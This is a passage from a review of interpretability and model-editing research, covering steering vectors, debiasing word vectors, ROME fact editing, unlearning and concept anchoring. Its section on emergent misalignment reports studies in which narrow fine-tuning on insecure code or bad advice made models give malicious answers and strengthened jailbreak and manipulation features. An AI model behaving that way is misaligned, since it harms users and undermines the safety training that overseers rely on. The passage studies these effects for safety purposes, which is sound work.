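The covariance, standard deviations σ and correlation all weight each token by its probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how much the push affects the output at all. Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept already is. Alignment depends on whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

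Suppose that the only possible next words are "green", "blue" and "red", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the aim is to make "green" more likely. Three small pushes have these effects:

| Effect of the push on the logits | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "green" by 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1 | +0.016 |
| Raises "blue" by 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.010 |
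| Raises all three by 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | undefined | 0 |

The last push changes every logit but has no effect, because only differences between logits matter.

In four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Shafran and Geva found that the output was sensitive to few directions in a given context. They estimated the effective number of these directions, and the medians ranged from 23 to 47 depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. The sensitive directions varied from one context to another.

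This helps explain why cosine similarity predicts side effects so poorly. Interventions along perpendicular directions need not have independent effects. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but adding either one has the same effect if later layers respond only to the first coordinate.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Gemma whose pairwise cosines were all below 0.02 in absolute value. They measured how often steering produced degenerate text on unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. Amplifying one of the features never produced degenerate text, but amplifying all three together at the same strength produced it in 58.3% of cases. The combined steering vector was longer, but random vectors of the same length produced degenerate text in only 1.7% of cases. The effects of the three features might still add up inside the model, as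 in Mueller and colleagues' experiments, and degrade the text only when their sum passes some limit. Whether or not they do, testing each feature separately would have missed the problem.

Responsiveness also limits steering. For a concept expressed by a single token with probability p, responsiveness is √(p(1 − p)), which falls from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to about 0.03 when p is 0.001. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the top 2.5% of candidates. Random pushes showed the same pattern, so the limit comes mainly from the context.

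A result from Sadeghi and Becker fits this account. They steered three models towards admitting ignorance on factual questions and measured the effect separately on unstable and stable errors. On unstable errors, which the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts, steering raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 18 to 44 percentage points. On stable errors, which it repeated at least four times out of five, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. A developer who tested the intervention only on unstable errors would overestimate how well it worked on stable ones.

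Alignment was the most variable factor. Shafran and Geva computed the best direction for promoting a concept separately in each context, and in most models two such directions for the same concept had a cosine below 0.2. A direction taken from one context and used in another kept at most about 40% of the alignment of the best local direction. Their example is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Pushing towards green at the last word has a fairly weak effect on the answer, even though the output is most sensitive there, because the push is poorly aligned. Pushing at the earlier word "green" has an estimated effect 3.2 times as large.

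They then tested the three factors on 16,000 ordinary texts with directions for 50 concepts. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that a vector for a concept made the concept less likely.

If a probe relies partly on directions that later layers don't use, removing those directions should improve steering without much loss of detection accuracy. Shafran and Geva trained what they call causal probes, which can use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for a concept. Median steering performance rose by 29% overall, with gains ranging from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so much of what ordinary probes learn does seem to help predict the concept but not steer it.

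These numbers overstate the practical gain, because causal probes often did no better than the simple difference between average activations. The steering score also measured only the target concept and fluency, not effects on neighbouring concepts. A high-capacity direction has a large effect on the output by definition, and some of that effect may be on those neighbouring concepts.

### What is left after removing a direction

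One of the best-studied attempts to remove a concept predates modern language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried to remove gender stereotypes from word2vec vectors trained on news articles. They computed the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and took the first principal component as the gender direction. They removed the component along this direction from the vector of every word that should be neutral, then rescaled the result to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both were equally close to every neutral word. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

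By this measure, the method worked perfectly. But Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the distances between neutral words, an effect they called indirect bias. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After the correction, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to the softball end of the axis between "softball" and "football".

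In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much indirect bias remained. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors, leaving out words like "mother" that refer to gender by definition, and used k-means to sort them into two clusters. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. They ran both tests on the corrected word2vec vectors and on GN-GloVe, a set of vectors trained to keep gender in a single coordinate that users can discard.

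| Test | word2vec, before and after | GloVe, standard and gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts original bias | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time, so most of the gender information remained after the correction. "Nurse" had moved away from explicitly female words but was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Across the vocabulary, a word's original bias still correlated with the share of male-biased words among its neighbours. The correlation was 0.686 in the corrected word2vec vectors, down from 0.741 before the correction.

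The arithmetic shows why so little changed. If two words have a cosine of s with each other and cosines of a and b with the gender direction, removing that direction changes their similarity to

(s − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

In Bolukbasi and colleagues' word vectors, occupations had an average absolute cosine of only 0.08 with the gender direction. If two words both have a cosine of 0.08 with this direction and a similarity of 0.4 to each other, removing this direction lowers their similarity to 0.396. Even if both cosines were 0.3, the similarity would still be 0.34. Most words therefore keep most of their neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it.

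As with the circle of months, the information survives because gender, like the time of year, affects the contexts of a great many words.

But some of the remaining structure may have little to do with gender. Gonen and Goldberg's examples of male-biased words include "rookie", "training camp" and "knee surgery", which are close to each other because they often appear in articles about sport. A method that broke up this cluster completely would also damage the vectors' representation of sport. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the 92.5% reflects stereotypes and how much reflects topics associated with men or women.

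These percentages don't carry over directly to language models, but the same mistake is possible there. If a developer projects out a direction for deception and shows that a probe along that direction no longer works, the test covers only that direction. A better test would train a new probe on the altered activations and check whether the model's behaviour had changed.

### Prediction, control and the model's own variables

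Gonen and Goldberg's classifier can predict a word's original bias from its corrected vector. This doesn't show that any system would use the information, although they give the plausible example of software that screens job applications. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, this is associational evidence, the lowest of three levels. Probe accuracy and the input scores of SAE features are also at this level. Such evidence can't rule out that some other concept, encoded in earlier layers, affects both the activations and the behaviour.

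Steering and ablation provide evidence of control. For example, Hoang and colleagues removed nine features that were active when Gemma looked up labels in a prompt. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%, while removing other sets of nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. So the model's success on these prompts depends on something the nine features carry. Arad and colleagues' output scores and Shafran and Geva's causal probes also provide evidence of control, but only for the kinds of prompts and intervention strengths the researchers tried.

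None of the experiments in this section establishes the stronger claim that a direction or feature corresponds to a causal variable, a quantity that the model computes and uses to represent the concept. A vector that reliably makes a model refuse may combine several concepts, be one of many vectors that would work, or act through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues suggest looking for vectors that keep working on new kinds of text, affect a limited part of the model, and combine with its other computations as the supposed variable should.

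A feature can be a real part of the model's computation even if its effect on the output is inconsistent. For example, a feature that means "copy the earlier word" could favour a different token in every prompt. FEGA's results are therefore a stronger argument against using most features as fixed controls than against using them to understand the model.

Researchers often blur these levels. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They add that this may reflect loose terminology more than unreliable results. They judged each claim's strength largely by its verbs, and authors who write that a layer "encodes" a concept may mean only that a probe can detect the concept there.

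A pragmatic reply is that a control can be useful without matching a variable the model itself uses. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks tied to their ultimate goals and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. If a vector makes a chatbot more polite without unacceptable side effects, a developer has little reason to care whether the model has a politeness variable.

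Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail in real use. This matters more when the developer can't test the intervention where it will be used. Politeness is easy to measure in ordinary conversations, but deception may appear only in rare situations that nobody has thought to test. The developer would then need some other reason to expect the intervention to work there, such as knowing that it acts on the variable the model itself uses.

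How finely concepts must be separated also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only a subspace that contains a group of related concepts, while editing knowledge requires access to the individual elements.

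## What happens to neighbouring knowledge when weights are changed?

Steering lasts only while someone is altering the activations. To permanently correct a fact, remove the influence of some training data or teach the model a new skill, a developer has to change the weights. Researchers have measured the side effects of all three kinds of change. Closeness between concepts predicts the side effects of editing facts much better than it predicts those of steering.

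### Writing one fact into a weight matrix

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model could no longer answer correctly. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time to see where this brought back the correct answer. Apart from the very end of the prompt, restoration was most effective at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. Most of the effect there came from the MLPs, the blocks in each layer that process every token separately.

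An MLP's last step is to multiply a vector k by a matrix W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is a key that identifies the subject and the output Wk is a value that encodes information about that subject. Their editing method, ROME, changes the value for one key.

To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME first computes the tower's key, k₀, as an average over short random texts that end with its name. It then searches for a value v₀ that makes the model answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a". Finally it replaces W with

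W′ = W + (v₀ − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k₀)ᵀ / (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

The matrix C records how large the coordinates of keys usually are and how they vary together, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which is why the edit is called rank-one. Multiplying W′ by k₀ gives exactly v₀. For any other key k, the result is

W′k = Wk + s(v₀ − Wk₀), where s = k₀ᵀC⁻¹k / (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

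Every other subject therefore gets the same push towards Rome as the Eiffel Tower, multiplied by s. If s is 0.3 for the Louvre, the Louvre gets 30% of that push.

If C treated all coordinates alike and all keys had the same length, s would be the cosine between the two keys. In practice C discounts coordinates that are large for almost every subject. Suppose that keys have two coordinates with average squares of 9 and 1, which vary independently, and that k₀ is (3, 1):

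| Other key | Cosine with k₀ | Share of the push, s |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5) | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| (3, −1) | 0.80 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.32 | 0.5 |

The third key looks similar to k₀ but is unaffected, because the similarity is all in a coordinate that most keys share.

The edit can also affect other facts about the tower itself. A language model reads from left to right, so the key at the end of "Eiffel Tower" can't depend on the words that follow. Under the formula, the edit therefore applies in full to any question that begins with the tower's name, whether it goes on to ask about the location or the height. Only the search for v₀, with its penalty, can stop the edit from changing the height as well.

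### Testing the neighbours

To measure such damage, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to write into a model. Most come with about ten "neighbourhood prompts" about other subjects for which the old answer is true. If an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, these prompts would be about other things in Paris, and the edited model should still rate "Paris" as more likely than "Rome". The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The last column shows accuracy on randomly chosen facts, measured after a separate set of edits.

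| Method | Prefers the new answer | Same, when rephrased | Neighbours keep the old answer | Accuracy on random facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 23.2% |
| Same, with small weight changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 23.4% |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% | 24.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 24.2% |

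Fine-tuning hardly affected random facts, but the share of neighbours that kept the old answer fell by almost half. A test on random facts would have missed nearly all of this effect. In one example, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After the edit with MEND, the model also gave medicine as the field of the physicist Robert Millikan. After the edit with ROME, it still gave his field as astronomy, the same wrong answer as before the edit.

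ROME's small loss of 2.7 points is weak evidence of precision, because the neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject, so its key never appears. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) describes a stricter test, CounterFact+, which states the edited fact before each prompt, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". This exposed side effects that the original prompts did not reveal, probably because the tower's name now triggers the full edited value, which later attention layers can copy to the end of the prompt, where the model is predicting the Louvre's location. Reading a false sentence might also sway an unedited model, so the edited model should be compared with an unedited one given the same text.

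CounterFact's neighbours are subjects that share a real-world fact with the edited subject, but they may or may not have similar keys in the model.

### Some facts ought to change

Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it, without changing unrelated ones. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model's answers should also place it in Italy, but still place the Louvre in Paris. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether the implied facts change too. The prominent editing methods it evaluated often failed to change them.

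In that paper, "ripple effect" means the updates that ought to follow from an edit, but later work often uses the term for unwanted changes. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the unwanted changes mainly to correlations in the model's internal space.

The ROME formula suggests why an edit can change both too much and too little. The edit spreads to subjects with similar keys, whether or not the new fact has any implications for them. For the tower itself, the search for v₀ rewards only the answer "Rome", not implications such as "Italy". Statements that start from a different subject are even harder to change. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit from the same fact stated with the Space Needle as the subject.

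Sometimes there is no agreed answer about which related facts should change when one fact is edited. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of changing the winner of the 1998 NBA Most Valuable Player award from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. It is unclear whether the model's outputs should then imply that Miller played for Chicago or that Jordan's team never reached the finals.

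### Predicting which facts will move

In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict unwanted changes before making an edit. For each fact, they took the activation at the last token of the subject, in the deepest layer that earlier work had identified as storing facts. They scored each pair of facts by the cosine similarity between their activations.

They then edited facts in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with five methods, including ROME. For 1,000 pairs, each made up of an edited fact and another fact, they compared the score with how far the model's output for the other fact moved. The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.92, depending on the model and method. It was between 0.70 and 0.85 when they instead measured the change in the log-probability of the original answer. An older predictor, which compares the gradients of the two facts, did worse in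 every case.

These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of output changes, which includes more extreme cases than a random sample would. The paper also gives two sets of results for what appears to be the same measurement on Llama 3, one from 0.80 to 0.88 and the other from 0.62 to 0.71. Even the lower set is far above what Raj found for steering, where the size of the cosine between two directions hardly predicted the size of the side effect.

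Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, so the cosine between two concept directions doesn't affect which inputs it shifts. A rank-one edit shifts each input in proportion to the overlap between its key and the edited key. Facts with keys closer to the edited key therefore receive more of the edit, although later layers still determine what effect the shift has.

Facts that lie close together in a model aren't always ones a person would consider related. In GPT-J, the activation for Kate Winslet's citizenship had a cosine above 0.7 with those for 1,257 other facts, about 11% of the collection. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links connected facts about different subjects. Some of these links reflect similar kinds of subject, since the five most connected facts were all about film actors. Baser and colleagues suggest using such clusters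 to decide which facts an edit should protect, but haven't built this into an editing method. Their score also counts any change in output, including changes that should happen.

### Breaking a ring of facts

Nishi and colleagues studied how editing affects the arrangement of a whole family of concepts. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged them on three rings, each in a different random order. On each ring, an entity has eight relations, one to each entity up to four places away in either direction. A typical fact is that a particular entity is two places clockwise from entity 5 on the first ring. They trained a small two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts.

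The network recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It also answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in ways it had not seen. Its internal representations formed a ring in the correct order.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace correct answers with wrong ones. They measured the resulting distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

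R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

D is the table of distances in the original network, D′ is the table in the edited network, and ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of D's squared entries. The next table shows results for the ring whose facts ROME was supposed to preserve.

| Places between the old and new answers | Change in recall, percentage points | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.84 |
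| 3 | −75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.28 |

Changing one answer to the entity next to it did little harm, but changing it to the entity one place further along destroyed most of the network's knowledge. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. They argue that an edit has to bend the ring to put the new answer where the old one was, and that a longer move bends it more.

Even edits that corrected facts the network had learned wrongly reduced its recall of other facts by about 22 points on average, and its accuracy on combined relations by 30 to 32 points. Across these edits, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in the loss of accuracy.

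Taken at face value, an R of 20 means that the edited network's distances between entities are roughly twenty times as large as before. If the edit had only rearranged the entities and kept the overall size of the distances, R could be at most √2, or about 1.41. A bigger change of answer may require a larger v₀ − Wk₀, which would also have a larger effect on every key that overlaps with the edited one. The size of v₀ − Wk₀ could then explain both the distortion and the loss of accuracy. Nishi and colleagues treat their result as strong evidence that the distortion causes the loss, though they don't claim a formal proof.

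The losses were almost the same on all three rings, so the damage in this network was general. The experiment is easy to misread as showing that damage is worst near the edited fact, but it varied the distance between the old answer and the new one, and even the longest move covered only four places out of 2,048.

A real language model withstood editing better. Nishi and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B Instruct so that its answers to questions like "which month comes eight months after January?" were one, two or three months too early. For each size of error, they made 36 edits using a successor of ROME that can make several at once. The larger the error, the more distorted the model's circle of months became and the worse the model did on a general reasoning benchmark, but the decline was gradual.

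### Unlearning and its neighbours

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch. A researcher chooses a "forget set" of examples and alters the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on them.

That goal gives a clear standard for damage. Suppose that someone removes the photographs of wolves from an image classifier's training data. A classifier trained from scratch without them might also be worse at recognising huskies. If accuracy on huskies was originally 95%, and is 90% after retraining but 75% after unlearning, then 5 points of the loss are a natural consequence of having less data, and the other 15 are damage from the unlearning method. (These numbers are invented.)

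*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) applies this standard to individual images. On images close to the forget set, including test images that were never in the training data, several unlearning methods deviated systematically from retraining. Average accuracy over all remaining images can hide this, for the same reason that random facts hid the damage from fine-tuning in GPT-2 XL.

A method that harms an image's neighbours may not remove what they have in common. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) unlearned single images from three collections of small pictures and then tried to reconstruct similar training images from the model. The reconstructions were almost as faithful after unlearning as before. The two papers' results don't contradict each other, because a classifier can get worse at labelling an image while its weights still contain enough information to reconstruct it.

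*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) proposes to limit the damage by choosing more carefully which weights to change. Older methods of this type look for the weights that contribute most to the memory of the images to be forgotten. The new method also takes into account whether those weights matter for similar images that should be kept. This has a drawback similar to that of subtracting anxiety from a fear vector. If a network uses the same weights to recognise the fur and ears of wolves and huskies, sparing those weights protects its knowledge of huskies but also preserves some of the knowledge of wolves it was supposed to lose.

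### When fine-tuning spreads

Ordinary fine-tuning has no mechanism like ROME's key to limit its effects to one subject. One surprising side effect is emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming (recounted in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2026). Later experiments produced similar effects by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in music and art.

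Fraser took this as a sign that "even highly abstract related concepts naturally cluster together in latent space". On that reading, insecure code lies near malice, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the other. But a change could spread between behaviours for other reasons, and the original experiment didn't measure distances between concepts.

The best support for Fraser comes from studies of the models' internals. Wang and colleagues used SAEs to find features that changed during the fine-tuning. They called one of these the "toxic persona" feature because it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. It steered the original model towards misalignment more strongly than any of the others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four other models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks,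 sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and weakened those for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant.

Models trained on different data also seemed to become misaligned in similar ways. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, using a direction computed from one misaligned model removed misalignment from others trained on different data. According to a summary published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, nine very small weight changes were enough to misalign one model. Six of these contributed to general misalignment, and two contributed to it only in the domain of the training data. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found that the weight changes themselves were similar across several narrow tasks.

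These results show that several kinds of bad behaviour can depend on something they share, which is different from many separate concepts lying close together. A single feature for a villainous character would link insecure code to cruel advice because such a character might produce both, just as opinions on abortion and immigration moved together in Claude. Ablating that feature could work well even if the model represented code and cruelty far apart.

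### Shared vice or shared format?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge the idea that all these models converge. They compared the misalignment directions from models trained on different data:

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
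| Qwen | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The direction for dangerous medical advice has a higher cosine similarity to the direction for a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos than to the one for insecure code. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the directions represented a family of related vices. The similar pairs share a conversational format. Format also affected how much misalignment the training caused, with an average difference of 52.5% between versions that had the same content.

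Li and colleagues then tried to remove misalignment from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Ablating the direction from insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%, even though the two directions were almost perpendicular.

Yet the same paper provides the best evidence that closeness matters. Before any fine-tuning, Li and colleagues ran the original models on the training prompts and on 822 varied user prompts, and measured each user prompt's distance from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, another language model scored how "evil" the answers were. Answers to prompts closer to the training data tended to score higher, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and score over twelve combinations of model and data. In the original models the correlation was only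 −0.07.

The correlation overstates how predictable single prompts are, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances before computing it, and they report the best layer for each combination. Open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the advice data, and they may simply leave more room for an evil answer. This wasn't a clear problem for insecure code, where the correlation was also strong.

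When Li and colleagues made models evil with an instruction instead of fine-tuning, the answers were more evil overall, but the average correlation with distance from the training data nearly disappeared. Fine-tuning has its strongest effect on prompts that resemble the training data, so it doesn't behave like a general switch to an evil character.

This fits a modest version of Fraser's idea. Training on one kind of prompt changes behaviour more on prompts the model represents similarly. But the distance is between prompts and may reflect format and style as well as subject, so it doesn't show that the model places its concepts of deception, cruelty and carelessness near each other.

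Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question barely changes its meaning, but it could greatly change how evil the answers were. Distance didn't predict these changes. A direction fitted to the evilness scores of other prompts predicted them better, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75.

### How much needs explaining?

Some of the spread may depend on details of the training data that have little to do with morality. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a Qwen model on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment. Earlier work had linked its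 onset to a sudden rotation in the weights, but they found this rotation only in the first round of training, and it didn't consistently track behaviour.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, arguing that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training a model has already received. Different kinds of bad behaviour would then appear together because that training had been suppressing all of them, whether or not the model represents them as a cluster.

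It also isn't clear that the behaviours appear together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately in eight models, using 13 sets of training data. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could show very different mixes of these behaviours. If the behaviours formed a single tight cluster, we would expect the mixes to be more alike.

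Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, studied why a model learns to behave badly in general when its training data require bad behaviour in only one domain. They found that a model can learn to give bad advice in one domain and behave normally elsewhere, but it needs an extra training penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of output probabilities differ. Without the penalty, the model learns to behave badly in general, a solution that fits the data better and is more robust to disturbance.

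However close the two behaviours are in the model, one can change without the other. Training links them because the general solution is easier to learn. A developer can change which solution is easier to learn by changing the training objective, but the new objective has to specify which behaviour should stay the same.

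## Can training reserve a place for a concept so that it can be removed cleanly?

Steering and editing both start from a trained network, in which nobody chose how each concept is represented. A developer who finds several features for a concept and ablates them can't be sure that the network has no others. Sparse Concept Anchoring is meant to make this search unnecessary. It uses a few labelled examples during training to pull one concept towards a direction chosen in advance, while the rest of the representation develops through training. A developer who later wants to remove the concept already knows which direction to project out or which weights to set to zero.

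Fraser and Wielopolski argue in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) that networks become harder to reshape as training goes on. They also argue that only a small share of the concepts in a large model matter for safety, so reserving places for those few shouldn't interfere much with the rest. They tested the method on colours, with red as the concept to remove, and presented it at an ICLR workshop in 2026.

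### The colour wheel

The first version of the experiment, in *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Extra terms in the training objective pushed vivid colours towards a plane, gave every vector a length of about 1, kept the vectors apart and pulled red to a fixed point. The hues formed a colour wheel, with red at the point Fraser had chosen.

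These constraints explain the wheel's circular shape, because vectors of length 1 in a plane have to lie on a circle. The network learned the order of the hues and their regular spacing. Fraser first tried training the network on simple colours before complicated ones, but training on all of them from the start gave more consistent results.

### How anchoring works

In the paper's version, an encoder turns the red, green and blue values of a colour into a short vector z, and the network divides z by its length:

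ẑ = z / ‖z‖

A decoder then rebuilds the colour from ẑ. In the main experiment, z has four numbers, and the encoder and decoder each have one hidden layer of 16 units, for about 260 parameters in all. Three numbers would be too few, because colours vary in three independent ways and a sphere's surface has one dimension fewer than the space around it.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a weighted sum of other terms. In the table, v is the anchor direction, u is a direction to keep clear, and D is a set of reserved dimensions.

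| Term | Formula | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | average of (ẑᵢ·ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs | all examples in a batch |
| Anchor | 1 − ẑ·v | labelled examples |
| Subspace | sum of ẑᵢ² over dimensions outside D | labelled examples |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, ẑ·u) | all examples |
| Anti-subspace | sum of ẑᵢ² over dimensions in D | all examples |

Suppose the anchor for red is (1, 0, 0, 0) and a reddish colour is currently at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The anchor term is 0.4 and shrinks as the vector turns towards red. An anti-subspace term for the first dimension is 0.36 and shrinks as the vector turns away from red. The two terms conflict, so Fraser and Wielopolski changed the terms' weights during training. They couldn't find fixed weights that worked well in any of their experiments.

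Fraser and Wielopolski include the separation term because, they say, representations otherwise crowd into small regions, which gives "inseparable embeddings that resist intervention". The method also relies on related concepts lying near each other, and the term allows this because its exponent of 100 limits the penalty to pairs that almost coincide. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, a pair at 0.95 contributes 0.006, and a pair at 0.9 contributes almost nothing. On an evenly spaced colour wheel, orange is 30 degrees from red, with a cosine of 0.87, so the term has almost no effect on that pair. The paper has no comparison without the term, so how much it contributes is unclear.

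### How few labels are enough?

Anchoring red took about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064, or 0.09%. The labels were deliberately unreliable. Each time a colour with values r, g and b came up in training, it received the label "red" with probability

0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

Pure red therefore got the label 8% of the time, orange about 0.8% and yellow about 0.03%. The network still put red in the right place, which is good evidence that the method tolerates missing labels.

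The 0.09% is less impressive than it sounds, because the training set had only 512 different colours. The 96,064 examples were drawn repeatedly from these, so each colour appeared about 188 times. By the formula, pure red received its label about 15 times, and the other 68 or so labels went to similar shades, such as slightly darker reds. Training therefore pulled some of red's closest neighbours towards the anchor directly, which partly explains why they ended up there. Fraser acknowledges this, but points out that the nearby shades could still spread towards black and white in the other dimensions.

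A text corpus rarely repeats the same passage 188 times. Labels for deception would also have to cover far more variety than labels for shades of red, so the experiment gives little idea of how many labels a language model would need.

### What happens to the other colours

Fraser and Wielopolski tried two ways of removing red. Suppression projects the red direction out of ẑ while the network runs, and weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the red dimension. The next table shows the rise in squared error for each colour. The first two columns come from the notebook *Experiment 2.4.1*, whose network had an anchor for red and a plane for vivid colours. The third comes from the notebook *Experiment 2.9.1*, whose network also used the two repulsive terms.

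| Colour | Suppression | Ablation | Ablation after repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.124 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Magenta | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.009 |
| Lime | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Purple | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Teal | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 |
| Grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

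Suppression leaves a pure red activation with almost no length. The decoder never saw such vectors in training, so its output depends mostly on its built-in constants. If these happen to produce middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the error for red, (1, 0, 0), is

⅓[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] = ¼

The measured error of 0.284 is slightly above this value. Fraser and Wielopolski call the value a theoretical bound, but it's only a reference point.

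They also predicted how the error should shrink as colours become less like red. Projection changes an activation by its component along red, ẑ·v. If the decoder is roughly linear, the output changes in proportion, so the squared error grows as (ẑ·v)². They assumed that training had made ẑ·v match a colour's similarity to red. They measured this similarity with their own formula, based on hue, saturation and brightness. The hue part falls steadily from 1 at red to 0 at 90 degrees away.

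Orange is 30 degrees from red, so its similarity to red is 2/3. Its predicted error is the square of that, 4/9, times red's error, or 0.126, and the measured error was 0.154. For yellow, the predicted error is 0.032 and the measured error was 0.046. Across all the test colours, squared similarity to red accounted for 99% of the variation in error.

### Is it precise if orange suffers too?

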